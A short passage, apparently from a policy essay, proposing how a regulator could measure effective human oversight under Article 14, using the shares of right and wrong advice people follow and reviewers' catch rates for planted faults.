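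A regulator who wanted evidence of effective oversight could ask for r and w, the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow, measured on cases with known answers and reported separately for rare conditions. For variables, the regulator could ask what share of planted faults reviewers catch and what share of sound variables they reject. Article 14 does not specify such a test, but its requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" allows one. The technical standards could define it before the duties begin.
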